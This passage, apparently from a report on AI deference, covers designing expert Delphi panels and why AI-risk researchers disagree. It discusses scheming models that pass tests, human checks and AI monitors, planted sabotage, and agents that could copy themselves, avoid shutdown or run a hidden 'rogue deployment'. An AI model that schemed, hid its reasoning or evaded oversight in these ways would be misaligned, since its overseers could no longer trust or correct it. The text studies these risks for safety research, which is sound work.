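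The largest recent elicitation on AI risk used fairly loose criteria for choosing experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries (the study that MIT Sloan described). Experts needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. A panel on deference could do the same, letting a security researcher skip the questions about diplomacy.

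Credentials are useful for finding candidates but not for ranking them. Hemming and colleagues recommend choosing people mainly by whether they can understand the questions. A short test would check this by asking, for example, whether an AI monitor counts as a human check if nobody could tell that it had failed. People who can't apply the study's definitions to such a case will add noise, however much they have published.

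Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 people, because groups gain little accuracy beyond about 6 to 12. They also want members who differ in age, background and specialty, which makes it likelier that they think differently. On deference, the differences that matter most are between schools of thought, so an organizer might reserve five seats for each of these:

- people who expect developers to have to defer and want to prepare for it
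- people who would never build AI that capable
- people who think humans can keep control with the help of AI monitors
- people who doubt that AI will automate AI research any time soon

Each school should nominate its own members, since organizers tend to invite the opponents they find reasonable.

Quotas guarantee that the panel hears the main arguments, but they make its average nearly useless as a measure of expert opinion. If 15 members put the probability that deference is necessary at 5% and five put it at 95%, the mean is 27.5%. If the organizer had chosen five members from the first group and 15 from the second, the mean would be 72.5%. To find out how common each view is, the organizer would have to survey a random sample of a defined population, such as everyone who works on safety at the five largest AI companies. The panel is meant to find out why people hold these views and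 whether they still hold them after hearing the objections.

Company staff are the hardest group to place. They know things that outsiders don't, including the evidence that Anthropic had METR leave out of its public assessment. But many of them own shares in their employers, and their answers could lead to restrictions on their work. These interests could bias their answers in either direction. A finding that deference is necessary might excuse a company that had stopped checking its AIs, while a finding that the threshold is close might prompt regulators to intervene.

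Organizers could have company staff present evidence to the whole panel without giving estimates. Or they could let staff give estimates under code names that their employers can't trace, limit them to a quarter of the seats, and publish the results with and without their estimates. A pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, put people from the same organization in different discussion groups. Academics and nonprofit researchers have conflicts too, such as grants that depend on a risk being serious, or a public position they would be embarrassed to give up. Everyone should declare their conflicts.

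Sponsors' influence also needs limits. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, but had no influence on how the team collected, analyzed or reported the data. Panelists with commercial interests took no part in the design or the analysis.

Even a well-designed invitation list can produce a skewed panel. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. That is about one in five, similar to the cyber-risk panel, which nine of 43 joined. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for such studies worry more about AI than other experts do. To include the views of experts who reject the study's premise, the organizer can ask everyone who declines whether they think deference becomes necessary at some level of AI capability, and publish the answers next to the panel's.

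### Briefing the panel and collecting private estimates

Misunderstood questions do a lot of damage in a small panel. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts to their pilot study, and seven answered every question. The team then excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were being asked.

To prevent this, Hemming and colleagues recommend an opening meeting, a few practice questions and a review of the draft by at least two specialists from outside the panel. Trial runs also help, though fixing one problem can create another. When Saeri and colleagues tried their scale on six experts, they found that their $10 billion threshold for "catastrophic" financial losses was too low, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They raised it to $100 billion but left the category below ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion didn't fit into any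 category.

The briefing should include definitions, capability levels and assumptions about rivals, but it's better to hold back other people's estimates and most of the evidence. Experts tend to anchor on any number they see, even an irrelevant one. Hemming and colleagues therefore give out background material after the first round, for the discussion. Until then, panelists may consult anyone except each other.

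Each expert then answers in private. Experts on IDEA panels give the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, and their best guess last, so that they consider extreme cases before settling on a number. When estimating a quantity rather than a probability, they also state how confident they are that the true value lies in their range. The analyst then widens or narrows the ranges to a common confidence level to make them comparable.

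Suppose an expert's best guess is that a company's reviewers will find 50 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. Her range is 30 to 80, and she is 60% confident in it. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60:

- lower end: 50 − (50 − 30) × 80/60 ≈ 23
- upper end: 50 + (80 − 50) × 80/60 = 90

Research that Hemming and colleagues cite found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level, although asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler. An expert who thinks the new range looks wrong can change it in the second round.

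Each added condition multiplies the number of questions. Asking for the risk at four capability levels, with and without human checks, takes eight questions. Asking them again about a developer with more lead time makes 16. Hemming and colleagues advise no more than 15 to 20 in a day, so these already fill a day. The 50 questions in the cyber-risk study took weeks or months of the experts' spare time, and tired experts start to give careless answers or drop out.

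### Exchanging reasons and revising

The evidence on whether discussion helps is mixed. In one of Dalkey's experiments, groups that only exchanged questionnaires were more accurate than groups that talked face to face on 13 of 20 questions, though the difference could have been due to chance. In another, Dalkey had students with extreme answers write down their reasons and showed these to the group, but the group's answers didn't become more accurate. Hemming and colleagues cite tests in which adding one discussion to a Delphi process improved accuracy.

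The subject probably explains some of the difference. Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa have few facts to share. Experts on deference have read different evaluations, worked at different companies and may use the same words for different things, so they have more to gain from talking. They also have reputations to protect, which is a reason to keep names off the estimates even if everyone knows who is in the room.

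The facilitator should start with the questions on which answers differ most, and ask what would have to happen for the high or the low estimates to be right. Everyone should have to give a reason for their answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version of Delphi in which only people whose answers fell outside the middle half had to defend or reconsider them. That is a bad rule for a divided subject, because it puts pressure on the minority and exempts people in the middle from explaining their answers. On deference, many people in the middle may have chosen 50% because they had no idea.

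After the discussion, the experts answer again in private and should explain any change. They may have learned something new, realized they had misread the question, or seen that most people disagreed with them. Only the first two are good reasons to trust the new answer more. In Dalkey's experiments, people who kept their first answers had usually been more accurate to begin with than those who changed theirs. Dalkey also suggested telling each person only where they stood in the group (for example, higher than 80% of the others), so that nobody had a median to aim for.

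### Combining and reporting the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that deference is necessary at a stated level of AI capability. Deference counts as necessary if even the best strategy that keeps people checking the AI's work would carry more than a 5% risk of catastrophe. The experts answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%.

The median is 10%. The mean is (1 + 5 + 10 + 60 + 90) / 5 ≈ 33%. A third method is to turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and take the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five odds:

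(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1.5 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.24

Odds of 0.24 correspond to a probability of 0.24 / 1.24 ≈ 19%. The same five answers can therefore give a headline figure of 10%, 19% or 33%, depending on the method, and an analyst who had already seen the answers could choose the method that gave the figure they wanted.

| Panel's answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
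| 1%, 5%, 10%, 60%, 90% | 10% | 33% | 19% |
| The same, but the lowest answer is 0.1% | 10% | 33% | 13% |
| The same as the first, but the middle answer is 40% | 40% | 39% | 26% |
| Ten experts at 5%, ten at 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twenty experts at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each method has a weakness. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to answers near 0% or 100%, so one expert who says 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the result by a third. If anyone answers exactly 0%, the result is 0% whatever the others answer. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, but in a divided panel it can depend on one person. If the middle expert moves from 10% to 40%, so does the median. The mean is steadier and easy to explain, but when most answers are low, a few very high ones can dominate it.

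Performance weights can matter even more. In the Great Lakes study, two of nine experts passed the accuracy test. If only two of the five experts here passed, the equally weighted mean of their estimates could range from 3% (the two lowest estimates) to 75% (the two highest).

The last two rows of the table are the best argument against publishing a single number. Every method gives 50% both for 20 experts who are all unsure and for two camps of ten who are nearly certain of opposite answers. In the first case, more research might help everyone. In the second, at least ten of the experts are badly wrong, and a government that planned for "a 50% chance" would be relying on an estimate that no one on the panel gave.

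A report should show every expert's final range and best guess under a code name, next to the combined figure. It should also include the first-round answers, separate results for each school of thought and for company staff, and the number of people who declined or dropped out. Saeri and colleagues put all their data online, so readers can try other ways of combining it.

### Timing and repetition

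An AI elicitation can be out of date by the time it appears. Saeri and colleagues collected their first answers in September 2025 and published the results in June 2026, nine months later. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so over a study of that length they would grow by a factor of

2^(9 / 3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

If the best public models could complete 27-hour tasks at the start, they could complete about 153-hour tasks, or nearly four working weeks, by the end. An expert who said "we'll need to defer in two years" or "not with the next generation of models" would have been thinking of very different AIs from the ones her readers were using.

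Asking experts about capability levels is safer than asking about dates. "If AIs can do X, the risk of keeping people in charge is 20%" means the same thing whether AIs reach X next month or in 2035. The cyber-risk panel used this format, and its estimates for an AI that can solve a given hacking task still applied after a better model came out. Anyone who needs a date can combine the answers with a separate forecast of when AIs will reach each level, and update that forecast without consulting the panel again.

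Answers about capability levels can still become outdated as experts learn more about what AIs at those levels are like. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation itself. The preparation can take as long as it needs if the questions don't depend on the latest model. But the organizer should try to publish within weeks of collecting the first estimates, since time horizons grow by only about 30% in six weeks.

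The panel should meet again when an AI reaches the next level on the panel's list, and after a few months even if none has. At least half of the members should return and answer the same core questions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether opinions have changed or only the membership has. New questions can go at the end, where they won't affect the answers to the old ones.

### Deciding in advance what counts as consensus

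Delphi studies have no standard definition of consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviews 287 of them and finds that most define it as a percentage of experts who agree, usually 70%, 75% or 80%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* mentions cutoffs from 20% to 100%. Among the earlier reviews it covers, one found that 89% of studies fixed their definition in advance, but three others found that less than half did. If 15 out of 20 experts agree, a team that sets its cutoff after seeing the results can announce a consensus by choosing 75%, or deny one by choosing 80%.

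A simple percentage also gives no information about the people who disagree. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* counted a statement as having consensus only if more than 80% of the panel agreed with it and fewer than 10% strongly disagreed. Saeri and colleagues used a five-point scale and required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. They set no such rule for the probabilities of different levels of harm, because they wanted to show the whole spread of answers.

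For a panel of 20 on deference, a reasonable rule might be that there is a consensus that people can no longer check the work well enough at a given level if

- at least 16 members put the risk of the best strategy that keeps people checking above 5%,
- no more than two put it below 1%, and
- at least half of the members from each school of thought are in the majority.

The third condition is needed because of the quotas. Without it, a panel could reach 80% by outvoting a school of thought that holds only a few seats. A matching rule should define consensus that checking still works, so that failing to agree on one conclusion doesn't count as agreeing on the opposite one.

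Dropouts can also create a false consensus. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds. If 70 of 100 experts agree with a statement at the start, and 20 of the 30 who disagree drop out, agreement rises from 70% to about 88% (70 of 80), although nobody has changed their mind. Hemming and colleagues exclude dropouts from the final average, which keeps the two rounds separate, but the report should also state what the result would be if the dropouts had kept their first answers.

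Experts will fall short of any strict consensus threshold on many questions about deference, and these disagreements are worth publishing. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* describes a British panel that required 85% agreement and listed the statements that fell short as areas of divergence. For disagreements that a Delphi study exposes but can't resolve, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design research together.

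### From an estimate to a trigger

An estimate has no effect unless someone has agreed to act on it. A trigger is a commitment to take a particular step if a particular condition holds. Triggers are easier to agree on early, while nobody knows whom they will hurt, than after a company has trained a valuable model.

An estimate that deference is necessary should lead to steps that are useful whether or not deference follows, such as stopping at the current level, strengthening the checks, negotiating for more lead time and testing whether the AIs could do the work. It should not lead to deference itself, because it is not evidence that the AIs are fit to do the work.

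The panel can also help judge whether the planned response is enough. Under AI companies' current policies, a dangerous capability triggers a set of safeguards. Murray and colleagues criticize these policies because nobody has measured how much the safeguards reduce the risk. To help fix this, the panel can answer each question twice, with and without the planned response. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts on average put the chance that AIs' dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at about 22% if organizations added no new safeguards, and 12% if they made "pragmatic" efforts. The study described those efforts in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different measures. A trigger needs a detailed description of the response. If the panel estimates a 12% risk with the response in place and the limit is 5%, the response is too weak.

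The trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose a developer thinks its checks will fail against AIs with a time horizon of about 320 hours, and it needs six months to build better ones. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2 in six months, so the developer has to start building when horizons reach about 100 hours. If it waits until the panel agrees that the checks have failed, the new ones will be six months late.

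A complete trigger might look like this, where level C means AIs that a company would rather rely on than the world's best human researchers:

> If at least half of the panel estimates that keeping people in charge at level C carries a risk above 5%, the company will not train a model it expects to reach level C until its head of safety has published a plan for checking that model's work and the panel has estimated the risk under the plan at 5% or less. The chair of the panel announces whether the condition holds. If there is no such plan within 90 days, the company's board decides whether to stop work on the model or change the trigger, and publishes its reasons. Training does not start until the board decides. The trigger expires on June 1, 2027, unless the panel has met again and renewed it.

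This trigger deliberately requires only half of the panel, because a company shouldn't need near-unanimity among experts before it takes a precaution. A decision to hand work over to AIs would need a much stricter standard, since it may be impossible to reverse.

The example names one person to write the plan, another to announce whether the condition holds, and a board to decide if the plan fails. If no one is named, everyone can wait for someone else to act. The person who judges the condition is also separate from the company that would have to stop, whereas Anthropic judges for itself whether it has crossed its threshold for AI research.

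Whether training proceeds by default matters as much as the names. If training continues until somebody objects, the company benefits from delay, but if it can't start until somebody approves, the company has a reason to finish the plan. The expiry date, about six months after December 2026, keeps people from relying on old estimates. At the current rate, time horizons will have more than tripled by then.

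## Why researchers still disagree

A well-run panel can clear up misunderstandings of the questions and spread evidence, but it may not bring experts much closer to agreement on the main question. In two experiments, people who disagreed about the risk of catastrophe from AI had months to persuade each other, and hardly anyone's view changed. Neither experiment covered deference to AI, but both tested the common hope that experts would agree if they talked for long enough.

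### Months of argument, few changed minds

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. According to Hadshar, who helped write up the AI results, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

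Some participants blamed the format, which had them debate in comment threads. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and waiting more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact, in an adversarial collaboration meant to find out what would settle the dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11 participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists worried about AI. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity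 never recovers.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They read background material, argued online and, every two weeks, had a video call with an opponent in which each summarized the other's views. By the end, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

The discussion probably contributed little even to the fall from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Only one cited something that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species survived the arrival of humans.

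Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so they had not simply failed to listen. But the team had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how undecided researchers would react. Disagreement may persist like this in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way, and classed about 34% of their answers as reporting changed beliefs, 24% as reporting none and 41% as "complicated". Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem.

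### What the two groups disagreed about

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AIs could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

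The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* uses an example of a fairly strong crux to show why the effect is so small. A worried participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. She will lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happens, but she thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't, in which case she will raise her estimate by less than five points, to 29.7%. The paper adds that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

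The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AIs seeking power, so the same result might persuade only one group.

Their long-run forecasts matter more for deference, and show that people can agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about when it will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

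A follow-up survey of the tournament's participants found a similar pattern. They estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%. Assuming the same technology reduced the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' from about nine to six, but most of the disagreement remained.

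Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. One commenter objected that this is a difference in outlook only if the worried group reasons the same way about other subjects, and is otherwise special pleading for one idea. The tournament offers some evidence against special pleading, because people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war.

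The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against actual outcomes. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

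This is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show who is right about the risk. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was not clearly related to how much long-term risk they expected.

Evidence on the METR crux has also begun to arrive. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR based this on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The finding is close to the kind of demonstration that the skeptics said would shift their views, though it doesn't formally resolve the 2023 question. Asking the original 22 participants for new estimates would be an easy way to find out whether their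 views have shifted.

### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Perhaps many AI researchers don't know the arguments for worrying about AI. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think it will have no goals of its own, people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the second see AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, because they think advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain power.

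Researchers fall only loosely into these clusters. Field included correlations as low as 0.25, at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. (Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with the 37% who said they knew at least a little about it.) Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning.

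The survey can't show that unfamiliarity causes the disagreement. Knowing the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to read about safety. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship program.

The adversarial collaboration is a better test of cause and effect. Its skeptics read the main arguments, and most of them questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, yet their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. So teaching people the arguments is not enough, at least when they are experienced forecasters. It might have more effect on machine-learning researchers who have never encountered them.

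Unfamiliarity can't explain why safety specialists disagree with each other, either. The 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project from the research nonprofit FAR AI, all knew the field and took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. They also disagreed about what mistakes the safety movement had made. The interviewer concluded that the field is more split on many important questions than outsiders may think.

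The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so some of the forecasts are out of date. The interviewer also couldn't interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff hold some of the most pessimistic views, so the real spread of opinion was probably wider.

### Groups and incentives

People may also disagree because they adopt the views of those around them. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the Effective Altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a major risk. The two groups moved in different circles, but these figures do not show whether that affected their views.

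In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may follow their peers to fit in, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trust their peers to change their minds only for good reasons. Either way, 20 panelists who watch each other closely hold fewer than 20 independent opinions.

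Other explanations for the disagreement are conjecture. The skeptics spent more time on each question and met more of their deadlines. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences, but nobody gave the participants a personality test. One commenter argued that safety researchers find it hard to lower their risk estimates because, if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. Employees of AI companies have financial reasons to give lower ones. Both biases are plausible, but none of these studies measured them.

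A survey that followed the same researchers as they changed jobs could help show whether AI companies attract people who are already less worried or whether people become less worried after joining. If they become less worried after joining, the cause could be money, new colleagues or what they learn inside, so the survey would need to include questions that distinguish between these.

### Checking work that nobody can test

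*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about arguments over AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts people's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Most of the main cruxes about deference are causal or moral, and these are harder to settle through discussion. People can quickly agree on a definition, and they can show each other facts. But discussion can't establish how an AI that nobody has built would behave, and people may never agree about what is worth protecting.

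One crux is whether people can check AI work on conceptual safety questions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it:

- "Number-go-up" work has a clear score, such as a model's result on a benchmark. Much research on making AI more capable is like this.
- Normal science has experiments, testable predictions or proofs. Much alignment research is like this too.
- Conceptual research has neither, so people can only think about whether it is right. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are typical cases, and so are some parts of alignment.

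Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking experimental work, and hopes that AIs could do a huge amount of it. Some of these experiments would help develop better ways to check the rest of the research, such as AI tools that help people judge arguments, or studies of whether an AI that is honest on checkable tasks stays honest on uncheckable ones. He doubts that such tools would always be enough. For example, he finds it hard to imagine them letting average online gig workers judge new research in string theory.

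He also denies that automating alignment research means handing it over to AIs. People could read the work while the AIs carry on, and step in only when they find a problem. If that works, human checks wouldn't have to slow the project much, which weakens the argument for deferring to AIs to save time. But it works only if people find the problems before the AIs have built too much on them.

Researchers could test part of this crux. They could collect 100 arguments about alignment, put a serious flaw in half of them, and have AIs make the flawed ones as persuasive as possible. Reviewers with the best available tools would sort the sound arguments from the flawed ones. If they got 90 right, people who think human checks are failing should become less sure. If they got about 50, no better than guessing, people who rely on those checks should worry. But the test needs flaws that somebody already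 knows about. On the hardest questions, experts can't agree which arguments are flawed, so a good result would still leave doubt about whether human checks work on those questions.

### Whether slightly flawed AIs would correct their successors

Redwood Research's case for deferring early relies on its Basin of Good Deference, where each generation of AIs improves the next. If no such basin exists, developers could defer only on other tasks and would need another approach, such as pausing for several decades or emulating human minds on computers.

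Suppose an AI makes a seriously bad judgement in 5% of important decisions, and each generation multiplies this rate by a constant. After ten generations, the rate falls to about 0.5% if the constant is 0.8, but rises to about 13% if it is 1.1. The first AI is the same in both cases, so testing it alone can't show whether the rate will rise or fall.

Researchers could give a small model a known flaw, let it help train its successor, and repeat this for several generations. If the errors grew, people who expect AIs to correct themselves should become less confident. If the errors shrank, doubters should change their views somewhat less, because they could reply that people understand the flaws in small models, while a powerful AI might have one that neither it nor anyone else recognizes. Epoch found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which slightly supports the doubters.

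### How well alignment is going

Experts draw opposite conclusions from the same models, partly because good behavior is weak evidence. Say an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is scheming. It passes a test that an honest model would pass 99% of the time and a schemer 90% of the time. The chance that it is scheming is now

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 28%

The expert is right to have barely changed their estimate. Had the model failed, the chance would have jumped to about 81%. A clear case of a model scheming without being trained to would therefore change optimists' views substantially, while pessimists should barely update after another year of good behavior.

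If tests were good enough that schemers passed only 5% of the time, a pass would lower the chance that a model is a schemer from 30% to about 2%. Developers could measure that pass rate by deliberately training some models to scheme and having auditors look for them without being told which they are. Pessimists could still object that a model that became a schemer on its own might hide it better than one trained to scheme.

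Some of the disagreement is about how hard it is to align superintelligence, rather than about current models. In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned against building superintelligence, debated Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they began by taking turns stating beliefs and raising a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signaled strong disagreement. A panel could use this method to find its key disagreements quickly, though members who raised their hands would not be anonymous.

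### Whether anyone can buy more time

Experts also disagree about how much lead time developers could get. The most direct evidence would come from a developer trying to get it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan in which one leading company stops work on more capable AI, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

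He contrasts this with a company promising to pause under certain conditions. Such a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals will behave, which companies tend not to do. A company that simply stops for a while can see how its rivals respond. If they joined in, people who think it's impossible to gain more time would have to reconsider. If they didn't, optimists about voluntary pauses should lose confidence, though governments might still be able to impose a pause.

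People also disagree about what happens after a pause. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks humanity is unlikely to stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a pause to scare off investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in progress. Only a real pause could show who is right, so the evidence would come too late to help anyone decide whether to begin one.

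### What human control is worth

wolajacy also holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Amodei, by contrast, says that no gain in efficiency would justify giving up self-government. No observation would settle this, because two people could agree on every consequence of deferring and still disagree about whether to do it.

Discussion can at least reveal when such a difference is behind an argument that seems to be about probabilities. It can also show that a difference in probabilities doesn't matter. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration said that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because each was "too damn high".

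### Whether the evidence will come in time

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving doesn't expect the most important debates to end until it is "too late to change course". He puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%, and says the figure reflects unresolved debates more than any precise calculation. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, before the debates are settled, so he wants a pause now. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that nobody may know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for countries to respond.

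Redwood Research is more hopeful. It thinks evidence can clarify many disagreements among top experts, and that AIs will supply enough labor to address many people's concerns. AI might also make it easier to study which ways of reasoning lead to accurate conclusions.

The record so far partly supports each side. Disputes about what AI can do often end quickly, as the one about the Mathematical Olympiad did. Disputes about whether AI can be trusted have lasted much longer, and better models may make them harder to settle. Irving says the latest and most capable models are increasingly able to hide their thoughts from people (*Media Monitor*, 2026). If so, as the decision to defer gets closer, good behavior will become weaker evidence that a model can be trusted.

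Much of the AI labor that Redwood has in mind would also become available only after a developer had deferred. The AIs might then settle many questions, but the decision to trust them would already have been made, and anyone who had doubted them would have little reason to accept their answers. AIs that people still supervise could help sooner, mainly with questions that experiments can answer. Developers could use today's models to start on the tests with flawed arguments, successive generations and planted schemers, without first agreeing on whether anyone will have to defer.
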